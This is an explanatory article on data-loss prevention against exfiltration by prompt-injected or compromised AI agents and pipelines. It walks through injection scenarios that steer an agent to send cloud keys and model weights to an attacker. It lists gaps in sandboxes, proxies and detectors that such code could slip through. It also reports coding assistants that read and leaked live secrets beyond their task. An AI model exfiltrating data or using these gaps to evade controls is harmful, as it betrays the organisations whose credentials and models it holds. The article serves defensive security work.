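# Data-loss prevention against exfiltration by compromised AI agents and pipelines

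## Exfiltration, data in motion and the points where a transfer can be stopped

Data-loss prevention (DLP) is a set of security controls that identify sensitive data and block, encrypt, hold or report its transfer out of an organisation. The idea is older than AI agents. *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010) urged companies that kept losing personal and corporate records to find out what sensitive data they held and how to keep it from leaking. The same controls face a harder problem with AI agents and automated software pipelines, because an attacker may already control the program sending the data.

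Suppose a company uses an AI agent, an AI model that acts through tools, to maintain its machine-learning code. The agent has a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer. Its environment variables, named values that the operating system gives each program at startup, include a 40-character key to the company's cloud storage. A disk attached to the same machine holds a trained model. The agent reads a bug report from outside the company that contains a paragraph written to make it send the key, and then the model, to an address the writer controls. Text planted to steer an agent that reads it is called a prompt injection.

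An agent could also attempt the same transfer with no attacker involved. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. It counts actions that follow from a prompt injection as instructed. This distinction matters a good deal for investigations but less for firewall rules, because the key, the model and the routes out of the machine are the same in both cases.

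Exfiltration is the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", according to the NIST definition quoted in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025). The main difficulty is telling whether a transfer is unauthorised. This can't be determined from the bytes alone, because the company copies the same model file to its own servers whenever it deploys a new version, and the agent uses the cloud key all day for legitimate work. Data in motion is data on its way between programs, machines or organisations, rather than in storage or being processed. The cloud key becomes data in motion when the agent puts it into an outgoing request.

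A credential is a password, key or token that grants access, and it rarely exceeds a few kilobytes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against data exfiltration threats* lists credentials and environment variables among the data that organisations should protect. A model artifact is a file that contains a trained model, above all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A pipeline is the automated chain that builds software, processes data, or trains and serves models. Pipelines need credentials to fetch code and publish results, and they routinely run code that outsiders wrote. A malicious software package in a pipeline can therefore do everything the misled agent can do, even when no AI is involved.

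### One transfer, four enforcement points

A glossary hosted by the National Security Archive defines DLP, following Liu and Kuhn, as procedures and mechanisms "to stop sensitive data from leaving a security boundary". An enforcement point is a place on or near that boundary where software checks a transfer and can stop it. Suppose the agent bundles the cloud key with some log files, saves the bundle to the company's cloud drive and emails a link to an outside address. That transfer passes four enforcement points.

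Endpoint software runs on the agent's own machine. It has the best view of the data because it can read a file before encryption and record which program opened it. It can refuse the operation, encrypt the file or raise an alert. MITRE's *Data Loss Prevention* (2021), an entry in the US non-profit's public ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures, lists blocking copy-and-paste, printing and file sharing as typical uses. The software's weakness is that it runs on the same machine as the program it restricts.

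Traffic then leaves through the network proxy or firewall, a separate device or service that can record the destination, time and volume of each connection. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the US government's catalogue of controls, describes proxies that log connections, block particular addresses and domain names, and use lists of authorised and unauthorised websites. NIST also tells organisations to encrypt data in transmission, for instance with TLS, the protocol behind secure web traffic. This encryption keeps out eavesdroppers, but it usually also prevents the company's own proxy from reading the contents and detecting stolen data. To read them, the company can use TLS inspection, in which the proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. Any secrets in that traffic are then unencrypted at the proxy, and NIST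 warns that some proxy designs create an opening for "man-in-the-middle" attacks.

The email gateway handles only mail, but it examines each message's sender, recipients, text and attachments. Because email does not need an instant reply, the gateway can hold a message until a person approves it, which is hard to do with a live web connection that will time out. It can also encrypt the message so that only the named recipient can open it. Encryption protects a message to a real contractor from interception, but it does not prevent theft when the recipient is the attacker.

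Cloud-application control works inside services such as online drives and storage accounts, through the provider's administrative interfaces. In the example, it can detect when the agent's account shares a file with an outsider, and block or revoke the share. It is often the only one of the four that can detect transfers between two accounts at the same provider, because those transfers don't have to cross the company's network.

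Few real transfers pass through all four enforcement points. If the agent had uploaded the bundle from its shell to a website, neither the email gateway nor the company's cloud-application control would have been involved. The enforcement points are functions more than products. MITRE's *Data Loss Prevention* (2020), a shorter entry for industrial systems, places DLP in firewalls, standalone network suites and host agents (monitoring programs, not AI agents).

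Blocking stops a transfer but also lets the sender know it was stopped, and a persistent agent may then try another way. A NIST control addresses a narrow version of this problem by having the system give the sender no feedback when a message fails a format check. An alert doesn't stop the transfer by itself, so it helps only if someone acts on it before the thief uses the data.

### Four levels of compromise

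How useful these points are depends on what the attacker already controls. The table sets out four levels of attacker control. A sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a container or virtual machine, that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Root is the administrator account, which has unrestricted rights over a machine.

| Level | What the attacker controls | What remains outside the attacker's reach |
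|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools only | The agent's choices, through injected text | All four enforcement points, and the software that carries out the agent's tool calls |
| 2. Code in the sandbox | Any program inside the sandbox | Proxy, email gateway, cloud-application control, and endpoint software that runs outside the sandbox |
| 3. Root on the host | The whole machine, including its endpoint software and the sandbox | Proxy, email gateway and cloud-application control, if they run elsewhere under separate credentials |
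| 4. A supporting service or the control itself | For example the proxy, the identity service or the server that supplies software packages | Only enforcement points that do not depend on the captured service |

At level 1, the attacker can request only what the agent's tools allow. If the agent can send data out only through an email tool, the software behind that tool can refuse an unknown recipient, however persuasive the injected text was. But the agent in the example has a shell, and an attacker whose injected text makes it run a command of their choice reaches level 2 immediately. Level 1 therefore rarely applies to agents with a shell unless something outside the agent reviews each command before it runs.

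At level 2, the attacker's code can read whatever the sandbox exposes, which here means both the key and the attached disk. Filters inside the sandbox no longer provide protection, because hostile code can simply not call them. The network proxy is still outside the attacker's control, but it constrains hostile code only if the network allows no other route out. Many programs use a proxy only because they are configured to, and code that ignores this setting will connect directly if the network permits it.

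Once the stolen key has left the company, the attacker can use it from any computer, without going through the company's endpoint software or proxy. Only controls at the cloud provider can then stop a transfer.

Root access to the host, level 3, gives control of everything on it, including the endpoint software and the host's own firewall. Defences on other machines keep working only if the host holds no administrator credentials for them. NIST's catalogue includes a control for isolating security tools on physically separate subnetworks. The stated purpose is to keep adversaries from discovering the defenders' analysis and forensic techniques, but the separation also keeps a compromised host from switching the tools off.

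Level 4 has no general answer because the remaining controls depend on which service the attacker has compromised. A compromised proxy may leave the cloud provider's controls intact, while a compromised identity service, which decides who may log in to what, may undermine several controls at once. NIST's "fail secure" control covers a related case, requiring that the failure of a boundary device not release information. It doesn't cover a device that an attacker has taken over, because that device hasn't failed and keeps working under the attacker's control.

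Attackers don't have to go through the levels in order. An attacker who plants a malicious package in a build pipeline starts at level 2, and one who compromises a supplier of infrastructure software may start at level 4. Defenders also should not assume that an agent will stay at the level where it started. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to design their controls expecting that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

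### A 40-byte key and four terabytes of weights

The two things worth stealing in the example are a 40-byte key and a model with two trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 4 terabytes, a hundred billion times the size of the key.

A volume limit is nearly useless for protecting the key, because forty bytes fit inside almost any message that the agent has good reason to send. A limit low enough to stop them would also stop the agent from working. Sending the weights would take about nine hours over a gigabit line at full speed, so a cap on outgoing data can slow their theft, and a monitor has time to notice it.

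Credentials and weights also differ in normal use. Credentials exist to be presented to other systems, and programs often send a token with every request. A control that blocked all outgoing credentials would break the services they unlock, so it has to check where each one is going. Weights have few legitimate destinations, most of them inside the company, so a large transfer to anywhere else is suspicious in itself.

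After a theft, however, a stolen key is easier to deal with than stolen model weights. The company can cancel the key and issue another, and can try to do so before the thief first uses it, but nobody can revoke copied weights. The defender of a model therefore has to prevent the copy or ensure that the copied file is encrypted and the thief cannot get the decryption key.

Stolen credentials can also expose the model. If the 40-byte cloud key opens a storage account that holds a 4-terabyte backup of the model, an attacker with the key can copy the backup without going through the agent's machine or the limit on its traffic. A key to the system that serves the model may be enough to use the model without copying it. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights and for running a model unmonitored. A defence of the weights is therefore incomplete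 if it leaves credentials in environment variables.

### What MITRE and NIST ask for

MITRE defines DLP broadly, as any means of finding an organisation's sensitive data, sorting it by type, watching where it goes and controlling its movement. Its examples are mostly things an office worker might do, such as attaching a file to an email, copying it to a USB stick or printing it. Among the attack techniques the entry lists are some that send data out over the attacker's existing control channel, over another network protocol or through a web service. For these, MITRE credits DLP only with catching uploads through web browsers or data sent over unencrypted protocols. An agent with a shell can make an encrypted connection without a browser. The entry gives little reason to expect that a product built for office staff will catch such a transfer, though it does not show that DLP is powerless against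 it.

NIST's broader control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires organisations to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test for it at a frequency they set. It covers both intentional and unintentional leaks. The accompanying discussion lists many techniques, including DLP tools, strict checks on protocol formats, disconnecting external network interfaces except when someone explicitly needs them, monitoring for unusual volumes or types of traffic, and looking for data hidden inside other data. The testing requirement is more useful in practice than the prevention requirement, because no organisation can show that it has fully prevented exfiltration, but a test with a harmless dummy file gives evidence about whether a particular boundary stops it.

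NIST is still adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI agents through overlays, which are selections of existing controls adjusted for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes the project, which was renamed in October 2026 after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project treats model weights as a component that needs protection, and its planned overlays include one for single agents and one for several agents working together. By that October, NIST had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but the agent overlays were still proposals. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* starts from the premise that the security of an AI system is closely tied to the security of the infrastructure it runs on, so much of the existing catalogue should still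 apply.

Related work is also at an early stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on agents' identity, authentication and authorization. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and mitigations for them, open for comment until 18 December. The voluntary joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more direct for an operator who has to configure a network today. It recommends restricting agents' network access, using a strict allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, with everything else refused) where possible, and sending any traffic that must leave through a monitored gateway.

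Defenders disagree about which property of a transfer to control. Some would inspect the content of what leaves and stop anything that resembles a secret or a protected file. Others would restrict the destination, because they think a short list of permitted addresses is easier to enforce than a judgement about what data means. One proposal, aimed chiefly at model weights, would limit volume so that a thief could not move terabytes out before someone noticed. Others accept that some data will get out and would make it less useful to a thief, through encryption and through credentials that the thief cannot use.

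## The case for inspecting what leaves

Companies that sell or run content-based DLP base their case on careless leaks, in which someone with legitimate access sends data where it shouldn't go. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Data in the AI Era* (2026), a guide from a US security supplier, describes employees who upload company code to ChatGPT for review, summarise financial PDFs with AI tools or copy work files to a private cloud drive. These employees aren't hiding anything, so software that recognises the file can stop the upload, explain why and suggest an approved tool, and they have little reason to look for a way round it.

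The suppliers also argue that knowing the destination isn't enough. A company that uses Google Drive can't block it, yet an employee's private account has the same web address as the corporate one. Palo Alto Networks' endpoint software therefore checks which account the browser is using. Even that check may not be enough, because a company may want to send a contractor its test results but not its customer list, and telling those files apart requires examining them.

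The best numbers for this argument come from public code hosting. Developers and coding agents often need to reach GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, so a rule that filters traffic by destination has to permit it. Endor Labs, a software-security company, quotes a count by another supplier, GitGuardian, of 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against a baseline of 1.5%. The agent may not have caused the difference, since its users may work on different kinds of project. GitGuardian could count only the secrets its scanner recognised, so the total is decent evidence that inspection could have caught those leaks, but it doesn't show how many others a scanner would miss.

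One such leak came to light in November 2026. Claude Code asks developers to approve commands and offers a "don't ask again" option. The security firm Apiiro found that this option could store secrets in a settings file on the developer's machine, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Some developers then published the file along with their code, which exposed the secrets without any action by an attacker. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords and cloud keys, in 1,994 repositories.

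Suppliers treat agents as another kind of careless insider. In *AI Insider Threat*, written for GitGuardian, McDaniel (2026) points out that official definitions of an insider threat are based on access rather than intent, so an agent with an employee's access fits them. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reported violation rates of up to 51% for workplace agents built on leading models. The agents failed to separate useful information from information that was inappropriate in the context. If agents mostly leak the way careless employees do, tools built for careless employees should help. This argument is much weaker for an attacker who runs code and disguises the data before sending it.

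### How software recognises sensitive content

Most products start by matching patterns. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* describes the detectors in Purview, the company's data-protection suite. Each detector looks for a primary element, often defined by a regular expression, a formal description of a string's format, such as nine digits in a row. Some detectors then verify a checksum. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, is calculated from the others, so only one in ten random digit strings of the right length passes.

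A nine-digit number could be a social security number or an order number, so the software looks for supporting evidence nearby. In Microsoft's example, the number counts as a US social security number only if a name, a date of birth or an account number appears within 250 characters. The whole supporting element must fall inside that window. The detector then assigns a confidence level of low (65), medium (75) or high (85), depending on how much supporting evidence it found. These values aren't measured probabilities, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that three in four matches are correct.

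Cloud keys are harder to detect because they are random by design. An entropy test looks for this randomness by measuring how evenly the characters in a string are distributed. A character that makes up a share p of the string contributes −p log₂ p bits, and the sum over all distinct characters is the entropy per character. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols typically scores about 4.8 bits, while English prose of the same length usually scores below 4. The test also helps exclude Git commit identifiers, which are common in software logs and often 40 characters long, because they use only 16 symbols and so can't score above 4.

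Entropy doesn't reliably distinguish real keys from fake ones, however. The sample key in Microsoft's *Amazon S3 client secret access key* runs from a to t, then through the ten digits, two symbols and the capitals A to H. It is obviously a placeholder, but because no character repeats, it scores 5.3 bits, the maximum for its length and more than a real key usually gets. Microsoft's detector handles placeholders separately, by comparing candidates with known patterns for mock-up and redacted values. Palo Alto Networks' *DLP Best Practices* recommends measuring entropy over a whole file to flag compressed or encrypted data that a scanner can't read, but a high score doesn't identify the contents, and many legitimate files are compressed.

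Exact matching checks whether a number that looks like a customer's actually belongs to one of the company's customers. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes the procedure. The company prepares a table of real records, adds a salt (an extra value that makes the results hard to guess) and runs each entry through a one-way hash function, which turns it into a short code that can't be directly reversed. It uploads only the hashes. To scan a document, the software picks out candidates with an ordinary pattern detector, hashes each one and looks for the result in the table. If it finds a match, it checks for other fields from the same record nearby.

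The table can hold 100 million rows, and the company can refresh it daily. A nine-digit order number no longer sets off an alert unless it matches a real record. A company could in principle register its own live keys this way, if it knew them all and a pattern detector could find them first. But pipelines often create credentials that last for minutes or hours, and a table refreshed daily would miss any issued since its last refresh.

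Document fingerprints can identify a file after someone has copied or edited part of it. A standard method cuts the text into overlapping runs of a few words, hashes each run and counts how many hashes a new document shares with the original. If someone copies half the document, roughly half the hashes still match. Microsoft builds its version around forms. An administrator uploads a blank patent application, for instance, and the software looks for filled-in copies. The administrator chooses how much must match, from 30% to 90%, or requires identical text. Microsoft's *Apply document fingerprinting for templates* advises against exact matching in most cases, because converting a file to PDF or adding a footer can break the match.

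Fingerprinting has practical limits that matter for AI systems. Microsoft's version misses password-protected files, files that contain only images and anything over 4 megabytes. The 4-terabyte model from the earlier example is a million times that size. Microsoft's version also misses documents that lack some of the original form's text, so it is unclear how much deletion partial matching tolerates. Skyhigh Security's *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints* describes a method that does cover files without text, but it matches them only by digest, a single hash of the whole file. Changing one byte changes the digest, so the method recognises only exact copies of those files.

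*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, September 2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations. Some of the screenshots showed billing records. Software that searches for text patterns can't match a number in a screenshot unless it first converts the image to text.

Trained classifiers are meant for material with no fixed format or wording, such as contracts or business plans. The administrator supplies examples that belong to a category and examples that don't, and the classifier predicts whether a new document belongs. Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier* specifies 50 to 500 positive examples and 150 to 1,500 negative ones. Microsoft says custom classifiers work only in English. Trained classifiers suit documents better than credentials, because a random key has no subject matter and the classifier can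 learn only from the text around it.

Sensitivity labels avoid the guesswork by recording a decision that a person or an automatic rule has already made. A label such as "Confidential" is held in the metadata stored alongside the contents of a file or email. Microsoft keeps it there in clear text so that other companies' products can read and act on it. Checking labels is fast and works for any subject, but it depends on the file being labelled correctly and the label staying with the data. A paragraph pasted into a web form normally loses the file's metadata.

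### A cloud key in an outgoing email

Suppose the agent from the earlier example emails a log file to an outside contractor to get help with an error. One line of the log reads "Amazon AWS Access Key:" followed by the 40-character key. A 40-character Git commit identifier appears much further down. A company rule blocks any message to an outside recipient that contains at least one credential detected with high confidence.

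The email gateway holds the message and extracts the text of the body and attachment. Microsoft's detector for Amazon keys looks for 40 characters made up of letters, digits, slashes and plus signs. The key and the commit identifier both fit that pattern and neither looks like a placeholder, so either could be a key. Amazon's secret keys have no checksum, so the detector can't confirm one from the string alone and also checks the surrounding text. The wording right beside the key is Microsoft's own example of a high-confidence match. The commit identifier has no such wording around it, so the detector rules it out. One high-confidence credential and an outside recipient satisfy the rule, so the gateway blocks the message, notifies the sender and records an alert.

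If the log had introduced the key as "Client secret (AWS):", the match would have medium confidence according to Microsoft's documentation, and the rule would let the message through. The detector has no low-confidence level, so a key with no telling words near it produces no match. Amazon's own scanner also requires a keyword, such as "secret key", to detect Amazon's secret access keys, according to AWS's *Sensitive data types*. It requires none for several kinds of private key, which come in files with a recognisable opening line. Requiring a keyword is reasonable against careless leaks, because configuration files and logs generally name the secrets they contain, but it gives no protection when the label is missing.

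Some ordinary DLP settings also need changing. Microsoft suggests pairing high-confidence patterns with a count of about five to ten matches, which makes sense for customer records, where one stray number matters less than a list. But a single cloud key can open a whole storage account, so the threshold for credentials has to be one. Microsoft also gives companies the option to let senders override a warning by entering a business justification. That may be sensible for a lawyer who needs to send a patent, but an agent can write a plausible justification in seconds.

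A detector's precision is the share of its alerts that concern real secrets, and its recall is the share of real secrets that set off an alert. According to Microsoft's documentation, high confidence produces the fewest false alarms and the most misses, while low confidence produces the most false alarms and the fewest misses. The documentation gives no error rates for the three confidence levels, so a buyer can't work out from them how many keys would get past.

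A company can get its own estimate by marking every real and fake secret in a representative set of files, running the detector and counting. Purview accepts sample files for testing and shows the matches at each confidence level. The test keys have to look random, since the detector is designed to ignore obvious dummies, and some should appear without nearby words that help identify them. Otherwise the test will mostly measure how well the detector finds easy cases. The company would also need to test again when the detector changes. Microsoft, for example, warned customers that stricter proximity rules in its built-in detectors might lead to fewer detections.

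### One policy in four places

A company wants the same rule to apply however the key leaves. In 2022 Microsoft announced 42 credential detectors that work across email, Teams chats, cloud storage, other cloud applications and Windows devices. Microsoft's *All credentials sensitive information types* describes a bundle that lets an administrator cover many credential types in one condition. The administrator writes the rule once, and each enforcement point applies it to the content it can inspect.

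| Where the policy runs | What it can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint software | Files and uploads on the device before encryption, including uploads to desktop applications | Personal, contractor and cloud machines on which the company has not installed it |
| TLS inspection at the proxy | Web traffic from machines that trust the company's certificates | Applications with pinned certificates, exempted sites and traffic that takes another route |
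| Email gateway | Whole messages and attachments before delivery | Everything that leaves by other means, and attachments it cannot open |
| Cloud-application interfaces | Files, messages and sharing settings in connected services | Unconnected services, and transfers that finish between scans |

Palo Alto Networks makes its strongest claims for its endpoint software, which classifies files on the device. It therefore works without a network connection and doesn't have to send files to a cloud scanner. It doesn't help with devices that an organization doesn't manage, so *DLP Best Practices* recommends at least restricting downloads of sensitive data to managed devices.

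TLS inspection works by substituting certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. When a program connects to a site, the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to that site and checks the real certificate. It then gives the program its own certificate, signed by an authority that the company has configured its machines to trust. The program accepts this certificate and encrypts its data for the proxy instead of the site.

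Some applications use certificate pinning and accept only a particular certificate or issuer, regardless of the machine's trust settings. They reject the proxy's substitute certificate, so the connection fails. The company then has to exempt the application from inspection or stop using it. Pinning protects users against impostors, so a company can't simply treat it as a defect. Palo Alto Networks also advises companies to leave banking and healthcare sites uninspected for privacy reasons.

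Server-to-server calls are the hardest pipeline traffic to inspect. When a customer database at one cloud provider copies its records to a data warehouse at another, the interfaces of the two cloud services may be the only places to check the transfer. A tool that checks them once an hour can report a bad transfer but not prevent it. Palo Alto Networks therefore recommends inline inspection, which checks the data before the receiving system gets it. For a pipeline, this means routing the call through an inspection service, which adds delay and another point of failure.

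### Extending inspection to agents

Suppliers began by adapting their products to employees who type into AI tools. NeuralTrust, a security company, offers a browser extension that can monitor, block or redact a prompt before the user sends it. The extension can also block attachments, but it can only monitor the model's response. Palo Alto Networks lets companies block uploads by type of tool, for example "AI Code Generation", so existing rules also cover new tools of that type. Another supplier, NordLayer, concedes that traditional DLP is better suited to file transfers and bulk downloads than to a few sensitive lines in a prompt.

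For its own assistant, Microsoft moved the check to the point where the AI reads a document. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* explains that the DLP rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot, announced in late 2024, removes Copilot's right to extract content from documents with a given label, so Copilot can't summarise them or use them in an answer. At first the rule covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services, because the software looked up each label through the file's web address. In 2026 Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced that the user's application would supply the label instead, which extends the rule to files on a local disk. According to Microsoft, Copilot still does not recognise the labels on Teams meetings and chats.

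An agent with tools can send data without putting it in a prompt or a reply, so newer products also check tool calls. McDaniel recommends sandboxes, better handling of credentials and deterministic hooks, which are ordinary programs that run at fixed points, such as just before an agent executes a command. Injected text can't make a hook ignore a rule, but a hook that scans the text of a command checks only that text. If the command runs a script that reads a key from disk, the key isn't in the scanned text, and a later check has to catch it.

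Configuration files for connectors, which link agents to outside services, can also contain secrets. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. GitGuardian counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, according to its report as quoted by Endor Labs. A scanner that checks what an agent sends but not how its connectors are set up would miss these.

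Inspection products also need to identify which agent is acting, and often they don't. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's credentials and bypass endpoint and identity controls. A log would then show the employee making the transfer, and a stricter policy for agents would not apply. Help Net Security's *Nudge Security adds browser-based discovery for shadow AI agents* describes a browser extension that identifies agents when employees view or create them, an approach used because many of the platforms have no adequate interface for listing agents. The extension finds agents that someone manages through a browser where it is installed, so an agent that a developer starts from a script on a server would need another kind of inventory.

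### The Copilot label fault and a leaking coding assistant

In early 2026 Microsoft's DLP rule for Copilot failed to protect confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential, although their companies had set policies to exclude them. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue", and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix. After the fix had arrived, the site tested Copilot with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". As it should under the rule, Copilot said that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

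ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". The first point means this was not exfiltration, since Copilot was showing users their own messages. The second is harder to reconcile with the advisory, because the labels and policies existed but the software didn't apply them in those folders. This kind of fault is riskier in an agent that can also send data out, because text that should never have reached the model could leave in its next message. Office 365 IT Pros noted that Sent Items was an easy folder to test. Checking a labelled dummy message in each mail folder after every software update would have exposed the problem without any knowledge of the code.

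In November 2026, *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a coding assistant had leaked live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant had access to live secrets from the start, and when it couldn't find a configuration file, it collected all the variables on the computer. It admitted to leaking production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. An AI model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, and network logs would better show what left the machine. The sequence is still plausible, and it involves no attacker.

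In a small experiment reported on a personal blog, Roleke recorded the same behaviour from outside the model. Roleke placed realistic fake secrets in six software projects and asked coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to help set the projects up. A proxy between each agent and its model provider logged every outgoing message. With that prompt, every agent sent out at least one secret from every project on every run. This was one person's test, and the request invited agents to open configuration files, so the result isn't a general leak rate. In this kind of leak, the agent reads a file and the contents go to the model provider as part of an ordinary request. A list of permitted destinations would have let all of these messages through, because the agent can't work without its model. Software at the position of Roleke's proxy could have searched each message for keys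 and removed them before passing it on.

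## The case for restricting where data can go

A content scanner has to recognise the cloud key in whatever form the attacker's code gives it, but a rule about destinations can block the key without recognising it. If the agent's sandbox can reach only three named servers, code that tries to send the key to a fourth will fail, whether the key is in plain text, encrypted or hidden inside a picture. Default-deny egress applies this idea to a whole environment by blocking all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an allowlist. The defender then has to list the destinations the agent needs, which is much less work than anticipating every way to disguise stolen data.

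Supporters of this approach also want to rely less on human approval, because developers who have to approve every command soon stop reading them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, since the agent could run commands freely within fixed limits. The article also claims that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". Anthropic's product documentation describes the sandbox as reducing risk, not as a complete isolation boundary. That description is closer to the truth, because the agent can still send data to any site on the allowlist, and an attacker may have an account at one of them.

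### A sandbox with one way out

The design first removes direct access to the network. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, an isolated copy of the operating system's networking with no connection to the outside. On macOS, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to Anthropic's proxy. Hostile code could ignore a proxy that was only a setting, so this step makes the proxy the only way out. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents, uses the same kind of kernel rule, so a program that tries to bypass the proxy immediately gets an error.

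The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't change it. It checks the hostname of each requested connection against the allowlist, which starts empty in Claude Code. By default, a new hostname triggers an approval prompt. A company that wants default-deny has to turn on the strict setting, which refuses unlisted hosts without a prompt.

Name lookups need separate control. Before connecting to a website, a program normally asks the domain name system (DNS) to turn the site's name into a numeric address. That query can reach a server run by the name's owner, and the name itself can contain data, so a sandbox that blocks connections but allows unrestricted lookups can still leak data. Claude Code's proxy prevents this by checking the name against the allowlist and then doing the lookup itself. It also refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, including the address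 from which cloud machines fetch their credentials.

Coding agents also have to install software packages, usually from public registries. A company can instead run an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of approved packages, and put only that server on the allowlist for packages. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) uses an internal package registry as its example of an entry that covers every repository in an organisation. Without a mirror, the list grows quickly. The preset for common dependencies in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers the cloud version of Codex, has 71 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. A mirror shortens the list but becomes a target, as the failure of one at OpenAI showed.

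The proxy can also limit what a program does at a permitted site. Codex's cloud version can restrict web requests to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, which normally retrieve information instead of submitting it. This stops an ordinary file upload but not a small leak, because the agent writes the address in a GET request and can easily fit a 40-character key in it. To enforce this limit, the proxy also has to read the method, which encryption normally hides. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) explains that the read-only mode of Codex's command-line version turns off one type of general-purpose tunnel because the proxy can't inspect the encrypted contents.

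### Restricting the account as well as the site

Allowlisting a hostname permits traffic to every account at that site, including the attacker's. The designs therefore add narrower checks. GitHub lets administrators permit a single folder on a server instead of the whole domain. The web version of Claude Code sends all Git traffic through a dedicated proxy, which checks the destination repository and branch before attaching the real access token. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, GitHub's agent can push code only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/".

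Cloud providers offer similar controls for whole companies. With Microsoft's tenant restrictions, the company's proxy adds a list of permitted organisations to each login request, and Microsoft's login service refuses accounts from any organisation not on the list. This blocks private accounts at a service while still allowing the corporate one. The proxy has to decrypt the login traffic to add the list, and the control doesn't cover services that accept a key or a signed link without a login.

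With a service perimeter, such as Google Cloud's VPC Service Controls, a company draws a boundary around its cloud projects, and the cloud provider refuses requests that would move data across it, even when they carry valid credentials. Because the provider does the checking, a perimeter can stop a stolen cloud key from working on another computer, which a sandbox can't do. The protection depends on the exceptions that administrators make for partners, remote staff and outside tools.

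### Gaps in the shipped products

The companies that sell coding agents have applied these ideas only to some of each agent's activity.

| Product | Network access by default | What the restriction leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's local sandbox | Sandbox off; once on, no domain is permitted in advance | Built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers, hooks |
| Codex in the cloud | Off while the agent works | Setup scripts, which run first with full internet access |
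| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | On, limited by a recommended allowlist | MCP servers and configured setup steps |

OpenAI also turns off network access by default for commands in the local version of Codex. The omissions in the table matter because a prompt injection doesn't have to use the shell. An administrator might let Claude Code's shell commands reach only an internal mirror and assume the agent can reach nothing else, but its web-fetching tool follows different rules. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine if a company wants one boundary around everything. By default, Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox can't start, so an administrator who depends on the sandbox has to change that setting.

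Most of these proxies also rely on information the program supplies. Anthropic's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the program gives and doesn't decrypt the traffic by default. The company warns that hostile code may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one. A custom proxy that decrypted the traffic could check more than the hostname, but it would have the drawbacks of TLS inspection. GitHub warns more generally that sophisticated attacks may bypass its firewall.

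### Permission that depends on what the agent has read

An allowlist permits the same actions whether or not an agent has read sensitive data such as payroll records. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make the agent include private data in a plausible message, and a plain sandbox will let it through. Information-flow control bases the decision on where the data came from. The system labels data when the agent reads it, applies the same labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before the agent acts.

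Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules behind FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read a piece of data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

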